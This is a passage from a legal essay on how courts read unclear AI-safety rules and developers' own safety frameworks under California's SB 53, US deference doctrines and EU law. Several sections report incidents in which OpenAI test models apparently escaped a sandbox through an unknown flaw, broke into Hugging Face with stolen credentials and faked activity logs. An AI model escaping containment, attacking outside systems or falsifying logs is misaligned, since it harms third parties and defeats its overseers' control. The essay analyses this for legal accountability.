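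Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a judge must first work through the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose, as if there were no agency to consult, and may defer only if the rule is still "genuinely ambiguous". The agency's reading must then fall within the range of meanings left open by that analysis. Even a reasonable reading gets no deference unless it is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects considered judgment. A mid-level official's speech does not qualify, and an argument the agency first makes in a legal brief normally does not either. A court also cannot defer to a new reading that causes "unfair surprise", so part of the fair-notice principle applies when the court decides what the rule means.

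Suppose Congress creates a federal AI regulator, which issues a regulation requiring developers to test whether their models give "expert-level assistance" in making biological weapons. The regulator later decides that this covers any help a graduate student in biology could give. If it published that view in formal guidance before a developer released its model, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would probably defer, because judging levels of biological skill requires expertise. If the view first appeared in the complaint against the developer, the court probably would not defer. And if the regulation only copied the phrase from the statute, the regulator would get no *Auer* deference, because an agency doesn't gain special authority to interpret a statute's words by repeating them in a regulation.

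Kagan gave three reasons for deferring to agencies, though only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. First, the agency wrote the rule and may remember what it was for. Second, unclear rules often leave a choice of policy, which agencies are better placed to make than judges. Third, a single answer from an agency avoids conflicting answers from courts across the country, as happened over police overtime. The first reason is weak for a technology that changes quickly, because, as Kagan conceded, it works less well when the drafters never thought of the problem. The third should appeal to developers too, since a company that releases one model nationwide gains little from winning in one region and losing in another.

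### Statutes after *Chevron*

For forty years, courts also deferred to agencies' readings of statutes. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. EPA let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as one source. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the question and accepted EPA's reading as permissible, even though the agency had changed its position over the years. Under *Chevron*, a company could lose even if its reading of the statute was better than the agency's, as long as the agency's was permissible.

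The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The National Marine Fisheries Service had required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at up to $710 a day, which the agency estimated could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. The statute allowed the agency to put observers on boats but did not specify who would pay for them in the Atlantic herring fishery. The lower courts deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court relied instead on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an ambiguity is not in itself a delegation of power to an agency, and that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves.

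Agencies still have some advantages in court. Judges may give weight to an agency's view of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. Judges also review an agency's findings of fact deferentially. Congress can also delegate authority by telling an agency to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The court must then find the limits of the delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

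A federal AI regulator's power over unclear terms would therefore depend heavily on a few words in its founding statute. If Congress borrowed the phrase "materially contribute" from SB 53 and added nothing, courts would decide what it meant, and the regulator could only try to persuade them. If Congress added "as the regulator defines by regulation", the regulator could set the meaning within broad limits, and developers would lose most arguments about the phrase. Courts could then also defer to the regulator's interpretation of its own definition under *Kisor*.

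Before *Loper Bright* in 2024, a judge could find a statute unclear and rule for the agency on that ground. Now the judge has to choose the best reading, which may well be the regulator's, and neither side wins merely because the text is unclear. But the parties may wait years for a ruling, and in the meantime the regulator's guidance on a statute is less useful to a developer planning a release than it used to be.

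Some lawyers doubt that *Kisor* can last. Kagan's defense of deference relied partly on a presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve the ambiguities in their own rules, and the majority in *Loper Bright* rejected a similar presumption about statutes. It also read the 1946 act as requiring courts to use their own judgment on questions of law, while Kagan had argued that the act left room for deference. However, *Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, and the 2019 majority had also kept *Auer* to avoid reopening many settled cases. A regulator can reasonably rely on the doctrine for now.

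State courts may defer to agencies more or less than federal courts do, because *Loper Bright* interprets a federal act about federal agencies. California's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that the weight of an agency's reading depends on circumstances such as the agency's expertise and consistency. New York's highest court gives little deference on a pure question of what a statute means, but more where the answer calls for technical knowledge. It accepts an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading is irrational or unreasonable. The Department of Financial Services, which can make rules under the RAISE Act, might therefore get more deference in New York's courts than a federal agency would under *Kisor*. California's Attorney General has no rules of his own under SB 53, so he would have to persuade the court that his reading of the statute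 was right.

### Reading protective laws broadly

Even with no agency involved, a court may decide that an unclear law covers the company. Under an old canon, judges read "remedial" statutes, which protect people from some harm, broadly enough to achieve their purpose. The Supreme Court invoked this canon in *Tcherepnin v. Knight* (1967) when it held that shares in a savings association were securities, which let investors sue over misleading statements under federal securities law. The argument for the canon is that people can design products to exploit gaps in a protective law's wording, while those it protects usually have no part in drafting it and cannot easily get it amended.

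Critics object that the canon has no clear limits. Antonin Scalia complained in a 1989 lecture that nobody could tell which statutes counted as remedial or how liberal a liberal reading should be. Almost every statute remedies something. A broad reading can also undo a compromise by extending protection further than legislators agreed to. The Supreme Court adopted much of this criticism in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), in which service advisers at a car dealership claimed overtime. The appeals court had read the exemption for dealership staff narrowly because overtime law protects workers. The justices rejected that approach because nothing in the act called for it. They gave the exemption a "fair" reading instead, and the advisers lost.

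That objection has less force against SB 53, whose drafters included an instruction to read the act liberally. But the instruction would help the state only where the state's reading serves the act's purposes. In Airbnb's case those purposes are divided, because requiring a catastrophic-risk framework for a customer-service assistant would do little for public safety. A developer that split one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold would have a much harder time arguing that the act doesn't apply. The canon seems best suited to this sort of evasion.

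### Going close to the line

Some companies knowingly operate near a prohibition and hope to stay just outside it. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a trucking company that sent carbon bisulphide, a dangerously flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel three times. On the third trip the load exploded and injured about sixty people. A federal regulation required drivers with such cargo to avoid tunnels and congested streets "so far as practicable", and prosecutors charged the company with knowingly violating it. The company argued that the phrase was too vague to support a criminal charge.

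The Court let the prosecution go ahead. Justice Tom Clark wrote that few words are as precise as mathematical symbols, and that it is not unfair to make someone who "deliberately goes perilously close" to forbidden conduct bear the risk of crossing the line. He also relied on the trucking industry's participation in more than three years of work on the regulation. His other reason was that prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route and chose the tunnel anyway, or willfully failed to look for one.

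Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the rule drew no line for the company to approach. The truck could not reach Brooklyn without using some tunnel, bridge or crowded street, and an explosion would have been as bad in any of them. A rule requiring "reasonable care" would at least have given the company a standard to aim for, he wrote, but this one gave it no starting point for choosing a route. He also doubted that the knowledge requirement helped, since such requirements normally concern knowledge of the facts, not of the law.

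The principle in *Boyce* is fairest when a company can tell which actions bring it closer to a violation. A developer whose own tests show that its model gives substantial help with culturing a pathogen knows that it is close to whatever "materially contribute" means, and it can hardly complain if a court reads the term a little more strictly than it had hoped. Airbnb, however, would not feel that it was approaching a legal limit by adding a small amount of training for customer service, and whether that training makes it a frontier developer depends on whose computing the statute counts. Jackson's objection applies to that kind of ambiguity even if he was wrong about the tunnel.

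### When an official gets it wrong

A company that phones its regulator for advice cannot always rely on the answer. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a nonprofit home care provider was receiving federal grants to employ people who needed work. It asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims for the government whether it could also bill Medicare for the cost of employing them. A manager there repeatedly said yes. That was wrong, and the government demanded about $71,000 back.

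The Supreme Court ruled for the government. The provider had to return only money it had never been entitled to, and it should not have relied on an intermediary's spoken advice about an important question when it could have asked for a written answer. Justice John Paul Stevens added that people who deal with the government should know the law and may not rely on officials' conduct that is contrary to it. Otherwise, a careless employee could in effect amend a statute. The Court did not hold that the government is never bound by its officials' mistakes, but claims that it is bound rarely succeed.

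If a state official told Airbnb by phone that fine-tuning did not count, the state could probably insist on a safety framework once it noticed the error. A penalty for the months before that would be harder to justify, because official statements are evidence of what a company could have known. Courts are even more forgiving of companies that relied on official statements in criminal cases. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have let the company try to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it into thinking it did not need one.

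### Purpose, advice and fault in Europe

EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. They give purpose more weight than most American judges now do. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice decided that a search engine was a "controller" of the personal data on the pages it indexed, partly because a narrower reading would have weakened the protection of the people concerned. The Commission can argue for broad coverage under the AI Act in the same way, because Article 1 lists "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims. But Article 1 also mentions supporting innovation, which companies will quote in reply. The Code of Practice also has its own interpretation clause.

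European courts expect companies to take legal advice, as AC-Treuhand learned. Schenker, a freight company, took advice and still lost. It and 30 other companies belonged to an Austrian conference of freight forwarders. According to Managing IP's *CJEU rules that legal advice cannot protect companies from antitrust fines*, a law firm specializing in competition law had advised that the arrangement was a minor cartel, which Austrian law permitted. After the Commission raided several forwarders, Austria's competition authority sought fines under EU law, and the companies cited the advice in their defense.

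In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company may be fined if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was anticompetitive, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the competition rules. Neither a lawyer's advice nor a national authority's decision exempts a company from a fine, according to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Legal advice given by a law firm* (2013). The Court's Advocate General, an adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule, had proposed excusing companies that relied on legal advice in some circumstances. She warned, however, that an unlimited excuse would produce legal opinions "tailored to the interests of the undertaking" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Not worth the paper it is written on*, 2013).

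Her worry is serious, since the company chooses and pays its lawyer. But Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, called the ruling very blunt, and it does leave companies in an awkward position. A lawyer's approval gives a company no protection, yet a company that ignores a lawyer's warning cannot argue that the offense was unforeseeable. The ruling is easier to defend for a cartel, which any businessperson can recognize as restricting competition, than for a question about whose training compute counts, where the conduct itself gives a company no reason to suspect a violation.

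The Court applied a similar test to data protection, which is closer to AI regulation, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen. Berlin's data protection commissioner fined the company €14.5 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. According to Compliance Week, a Berlin court reversed the fine in 2021 because the authorities had not blamed any particular person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that they did not need to. A regulator may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* explains that this includes cases where the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it did not know.

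The AI Act also requires intention or negligence for fines on developers of general-purpose models. If the Court applies the same test here, a developer that misreads a vague duty in good faith will still pay a fine if a careful company would have seen the problem. It should avoid the fine if the text gave no warning. A developer would therefore do better to argue that a careful reader could not have noticed the problem than to rely on what its lawyers told it.

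### Does deference reward vague drafting?

In a 1996 article, a year before *Auer*, the law professor John Manning made the best-known case against deference to agencies' readings of their own rules. When Congress writes a vague statute, someone else decides what it means, so Congress has a reason to be clear about what it cares about. An agency that receives deference loses nothing by writing a vague regulation, because it decides the meaning itself. It can adopt a loose text now and choose a specific meaning later without repeating the public consultation that a new regulation requires, which takes one to three years on average. Companies cannot object during the consultation to a requirement they do not yet know about. Scalia, who had once accepted this kind of deference, was eventually persuaded and called for the Supreme Court to reconsider it.

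Manning knew that agencies also have reasons to write clearly. Clear rules are easier to enforce, help control an agency's own staff and bind the next administration. But he thought the temptation to be vague was stronger. In *Kisor*, Kagan and three colleagues thought the incentive to be clear was stronger, and wrote that there was "scarcely an anecdote" of an agency writing a vague rule because of *Auer*.

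Walters (2019), in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, tested the argument on 1,218 final rules with large economic effects, published by 28 federal departments, agencies and boards between 1982 and 2016. The rules contained about 19 million words. He used software to score each text on four measures. *Legal vagueness* is the share of words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "feasible". *Laxity* is the share of permissive words such as "may" minus the share of commands such as "must". *Cognitive complexity* measures how much a text weighs several considerations instead of giving a plain instruction. *Polysemy* measures how general the words are, so "fruit" scores higher than "orange". To check the measures, he had twelve people rate sentences from food-labeling rules, and they could tell the high-scoring sentences from the low-scoring ones.

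A higher score means a vaguer text on every measure. The last column compares the yearly trend from 1997 onward with the earlier trend. It shows a range because Walters ran three versions of the model.

| Measure | Average before *Auer* | Average after *Auer* | Change in yearly trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vagueness | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.000 to 0.006 |
| Laxity | −0.603 | −0.462 | −0.040 to −0.031 |
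| Cognitive complexity | −0.208 | 0.105 | 0.074 to 0.109 |
| Polysemy | 4.63 | 4.40 | −0.015 to −0.011 |

Rules issued after *Auer* scored significantly lower on legal vagueness and polysemy, and significantly higher on laxity. But laxity had been rising before 1997 and began to fall afterwards. This was the only statistically significant change of trend, and it goes against Manning's prediction. The first of the three versions of the analysis controlled for the department, the second added the vagueness of the rule's explanatory preamble, as a stand-in for how vague the subject was, and the third added party politics.

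In other tests, Walters found no shift in trends toward vagueness after 2005 or 2011, when courts began citing *Auer* more often. Agencies that had recently won more *Auer* cases did not generally write vaguer rules a year or two later, although one measure, polysemy, rose after two years. A survey he cites may explain why he found so little effect. Only 53% of the officials who drafted rules knew the doctrine by name, compared with 94% for *Chevron*.

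The study is decent evidence that *Auer* did not cause a large, general move toward vague drafting. It is weaker evidence that the doctrine had no effect, and Walters accepts that a null result cannot establish that. Courts had been deferring in some form since 1945, so 1997 is not a clean starting point, and no federal agencies were outside the doctrine to serve as a comparison group. Bonett, in *Testing the Effects of Auer Deference*, objects that a combined trend can hide opposite trends in its parts, even within a single agency. The sample also leaves out independent agencies such as the FCC, a form an AI regulator might take.

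Word counts also detect only some kinds of unclear drafting. A definition full of precise words and an exact number would probably score as clear on most of these measures, even though it leaves open whose computing counts toward a fine-tuned model's total.

Another argument against *Auer* does not depend on drafters' motives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Response to Prof. Ronald Levin on 'Auer Deference'* conceded that a defender of the doctrine had refuted one of the three usual criticisms, but maintained that deference lets agencies take procedural shortcuts, citing EPA's regional haze rules as an example. Even an agency that writes as clearly as it can may, years later, use an unforeseen gap to impose something new without consultation. For AI rules, this seems a more realistic danger than deliberate vagueness, since gaps will appear as the technology changes.

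### Orders, fines and prosecutions

These doctrines can all apply to the same unclear rule, and which ones matter most depends on what the regulator wants from the company. If it seeks only an order changing future conduct, the company has the least protection. Fair notice is no defense, since the order itself gives notice. Deference, a broad reading of a protective statute and the rule against relying on wrong official advice all apply in full. In Airbnb's case, a state with power to issue such an order would only need to persuade a court that its reading was right or, under a more deferential approach, reasonable. Airbnb would then have to publish a framework or stop using the model.

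To fine a company for past conduct, a regulator must show more than that its reading of the rule is correct. In the United States, it must also show that the company could have worked out that reading in time, and under *Kisor* courts may not defer to a surprising new reading in the first place. In Europe, the regulator must show intention or negligence, but an honest mistake about the law is no excuse if a careful company would have avoided it. The two systems therefore differ most on fines.

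The law favors the company more in a criminal prosecution, but acting close to the limit of a rule is still risky. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Apel* (2014) that it had never held that courts owe deference to the government's reading of a criminal statute. Under the rule of lenity, courts also favor the accused if real doubt remains about what a statute means. *United States v. Harriss* (1954) requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, but doubtful cases at the margin do not make a statute void if its core is plain. The trucking company in *Boyce* had to stand trial on a rule that three justices could not make sense of. Even so, the prosecutors had to prove what the company knew about other routes, which a regulator seeking an order would not need to do.

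## What if the company wrote the unclear rule itself?

GE, Howmet and xAI all argued about words that a legislature or an agency had chosen. Under SB 53, the disputed words are often the developer's own, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow the safety framework it publishes. In a dispute, a court would have to decide what the company's wording meant.

### What SB 53 makes binding

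In SB 53, the California Legislature required every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set any of those thresholds or mitigations. The developer must also describe how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report, so it partly determines the scope of its own statutory duty.

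Developers can rewrite their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks either. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

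SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation with no such exception. Suppose a developer misreads its framework, skips a safeguard, and announces that it has complied. If its reading was reasonable, the announcement is lawful, but the state can still seek a penalty for the missing safeguard.

Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Late in the law's passage, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But they preserved all remedies under other laws.

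SB 53 requires "the provisions of this act" to be construed liberally, but a company's framework is not one of those provisions. The legislature therefore gave judges no guidance on how to read an unclear framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cybersecurity and lists the safeguards that each rating requires. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new coding model. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution because it could not rule that level out.

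The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a High rating for cybersecurity was supposed to trigger safeguards against *misalignment*, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

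OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating alone required these safeguards whenever OpenAI used the model internally. According to the note, OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so on its reading the framework required nothing more.

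However, OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that models perform by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

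The system card contains evidence for both sides. A US government testing center found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model met a condition that nobody could measure well.

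If the broader reading is right, OpenAI would probably struggle to show it complied. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but it conceded that the monitoring took place after the fact and would not adequately support a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and concluded that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with safety laws, including SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an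 investigation.

OpenAI may well have intended the sentence to mean what it now says it means, but the timing weakens its case. Under SB 53, the company could have amended the sentence before the release and published a justification. The complaint would then have lost most of its basis, and the public would have seen OpenAI narrowing a promise. Instead, OpenAI left the old text in force and announced the narrower meaning along with the release that depended on it. Courts rarely defer to an agency that first explains its regulation in a legal brief, and a company's late explanation deserves similar suspicion.

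The note helps OpenAI against a charge of making misleading statements, because OpenAI disclosed its reading and its doubts about testing, but not against a charge of failing to follow the framework. That charge has no good-faith exception.

### Hugging Face and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with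 internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in partly with stolen credentials.

Critics asked whether the models had crossed the "Critical" threshold, the level above High. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. A model could find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

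Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported that, since the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because they might require a more serious exploit than any the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

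The second route to Critical seems to favor the critics, because it does not depend on severity. OpenAI had asked the models to pass a hacking test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI could argue that the strategy was not new, because using stolen credentials is an old technique. It could also question whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, although Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

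When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI made neither argument. A spokesperson said this was "an unprecedented incident" and that OpenAI would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. While the question stayed open, OpenAI alone decided whether its promise to halt applied.

In February, OpenAI had argued that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. That reading also became awkward, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". By narrowing its promise, OpenAI had made it clearer when the promise would apply, and in July that condition seemed to be met.

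The Preparedness Framework's legal force is less clear. Nolan's February article described OpenAI's commitments as binding under California law, while the July article called the framework voluntary. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The state could argue that any published document fitting that description binds the company. A developer could reply that only the document it adopted to comply with the act counts. That reading would let the developer choose which of its promises the state can enforce.

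SB 53's reporting duty did not help the state either. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one instead covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the state could at least argue that the company owed it a report.

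### The Attorney General sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and he sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its title page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that it tested its models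 under strict control and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Under these laws, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the danger, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty after a violation. He can also argue that the testing was dangerous without first proving what "of all severity levels" means. The framework still matters as evidence, because a company that publishes safety promises and breaks them may have misled the public. Unclear wording will probably matter less on that claim than in a suit for breach of the framework, since the question is what impression the company gave.

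The Unfair Competition Law also allows suits over conduct that breaks another statute, so a plaintiff could use it to sue over a violation of SB 53. Even then, a court might decide the case on nuisance and deception without ruling on what a framework's unclear terms require.

### Reading a text against its drafter

Contract law has a rule called *contra proferentem*: when wording is unclear, a court should prefer the reasonable reading that is worse for the party who wrote it. Under California's Civil Code, if the other rules of interpretation leave a doubt, a court should read a contract's language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist".

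The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995). Arbitrators had awarded Antonio and Diana Mastrobuono $400,000 in punitive damages in a dispute with their stockbroker. The broker's standard agreement specified New York law, which did not let arbitrators award punitive damages, but other parts of the agreement suggested that they could. The Court restored the award. The justices reasoned that the broker had drafted the ambiguous document, so the ambiguity should not be resolved in its favor. The Mastrobuonos had not chosen the wording and probably did not know that it might prevent them from receiving punitive damages.

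There are several reasons to resolve an ambiguity against the drafter. The drafter can prevent it most easily, often by adding a sentence. The drafter may also know about the ambiguity and keep quiet, hoping to choose the convenient meaning later. And if drafters lose close cases, they have a reason to write clearly.

Courts apply the rule most readily to insurance. An insurer sells the same policy to thousands of people and sees how their claims turn out, while a policyholder may discover an ambiguity only after a fire, too late to buy other cover. The insurer can spread the cost of a lost case across its premiums and fix the wording in next year's policy. The protection is weaker for a large company that negotiated the wording itself. Critics add that insurers sometimes keep a clause that courts have found ambiguous, because a known interpretation is easier to price than a new one.

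*Contra proferentem*, the rule that ambiguous terms are read against whoever drafted them, does not show what the parties meant. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). After a hacker tricked an employee of a lighting retailer into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 workers, one of them, Frank Varela, sought arbitration on behalf of them all. His employment agreement was ambiguous about group arbitration, so an appeals court read it against the employer. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *contra proferentem* rests on public policy and applies only after a court has failed to work out the parties' intent, so it could not show that the company had agreed to group arbitration.

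### Does the rule fit a safety framework?

A framework has a single drafter even more clearly than an insurance policy does, because nobody outside the company negotiates it and no regulator approves it. The company knows what it meant by "in conjunction with" and whether it can test for the capability the phrase refers to. It can also correct the text at any time before a release. Outsiders may not learn that they misunderstood a promise until the company has acted on its own reading, just as a policyholder may not learn that they misunderstood a policy until after a fire.

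Reading an unclear framework against the company that wrote it is consistent with fair notice, which protects companies from unclear rules, because both put the loss on whoever wrote the unclear words. The state should bear the doubt about "materially contribute" in SB 53 because it wrote that phrase. The developer should bear the doubt about "in conjunction with" in its own framework, since it can hardly claim that it lacked notice of what its own sentence meant. If a framework copies a term from the statute, the state should still bear the doubt because it drafted that term.

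US consumer protection law already works somewhat like this. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy on deception, a seller whose claim has several reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. The buyer does not have to prove that the seller intended the false meaning.

There are objections to reading an unclear framework against the company that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, and the public gave nothing in return for it. SB 53 also imposes penalties, and a court may be reluctant to fine a company under a rule meant to divide losses between private parties. OpenAI could argue, following the reasoning in *Lamps Plus*, that such a rule cannot prove it ever promised the safeguard. The reply is that SB 53 binds companies to the text they publish. If their unpublished intentions controlled, the public could not tell from a framework what a developer had to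 do.

The best version of the rule is probably modest. A court would first read the framework as an informed outsider would have on the day of the release, along with any clarification the company had already published. It would apply *contra proferentem* only if two reasonable readings remained. The company's good faith could then reduce the penalty, which SB 53 already ties to severity.

Under that approach, OpenAI would nearly lose the argument by relying on its best-known defense. The company called its wording ambiguous and admitted that it "could give the impression" of a wider duty, so it conceded that the Midas Project's reading was at least possible. It would do better to argue that the framework had always clearly required the extra safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. A finding against OpenAI would mean only that it had broken its promise, and GPT-5.3-Codex could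 still have been safe to release without those safeguards.

The wording of other frameworks has caused similar trouble. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes for the Midas Project and so takes one side in the OpenAI dispute, but two of her examples are useful here. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones. Any reasonable reading of "material increase" would seem to include this gain, so a court would hardly need a special rule for unclear text.

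xAI's framework had a number instead. The company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The number was exact, but the framework's coverage was open to argument. Reading the text against xAI would have settled the matter, because nothing in the promise as Gallagher describes it exempted coding models. All this happened in 2025, before SB 53 made any framework binding.

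### Will companies promise less?

The main practical argument against strict reading is that companies will respond by promising less. SB 53 requires a framework but sets almost no minimum for its content. A lawyer who expects judges to resolve every doubt against the company will advise it to delete the ambitious sentences or replace "we will" with "we may". The public could end up with clear documents that commit companies to very little.

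Anthropic's conduct offers some support for this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy made detailed commitments, including to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defined tiers of risk but attached no binding mitigations, while the scaling policy remained voluntary. If the separation holds up legally, the state can enforce only the new framework.

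However, no court had read a framework strictly when Anthropic did this. The prospect of any legal enforcement seems to have been enough, so a gentler rule of interpretation might not have changed much. Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026 by dropping the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's chief scientist pointed to competitors who were moving ahead. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises. Competition can explain these retreats even without legal pressure.

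The size of the penalty also matters. Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion at the time. A fine that small is unlikely to make a company rewrite its safety policy, however a judge reads the text. A suit like Bonta's could affect a company far more, because it can lead to a court order over how the company tests its models. But it can also cover statements in blog posts and interviews, so putting less in the framework would protect the company only partly.

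Under *contra proferentem*, a company can make an ambitious promise without penalty as long as the promise is clear. OpenAI could have promised misalignment safeguards for every High model, or only for High models that passed a named test of autonomy, and the rule would not have applied to either promise. But developers write these promises before they know what their models will be able to do, and they cannot always foresee which words will turn out to be unclear. A cautious company might therefore cut a useful promise that it would have kept.

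Insurers face the same temptation, but their customers can compare policies, and the law often sets a minimum level of cover. Few people choose a chatbot by its safety framework. Strict reading would therefore be safer alongside some required content, because a company could then clarify its duties but not remove them. Even without such a minimum, the modest version of the rule seems better than letting companies choose the meaning after the fact. A promise that a company can reinterpret on release day gives the public little protection, so losing some of those promises would do little harm.

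### New York's rules and Illinois's auditors

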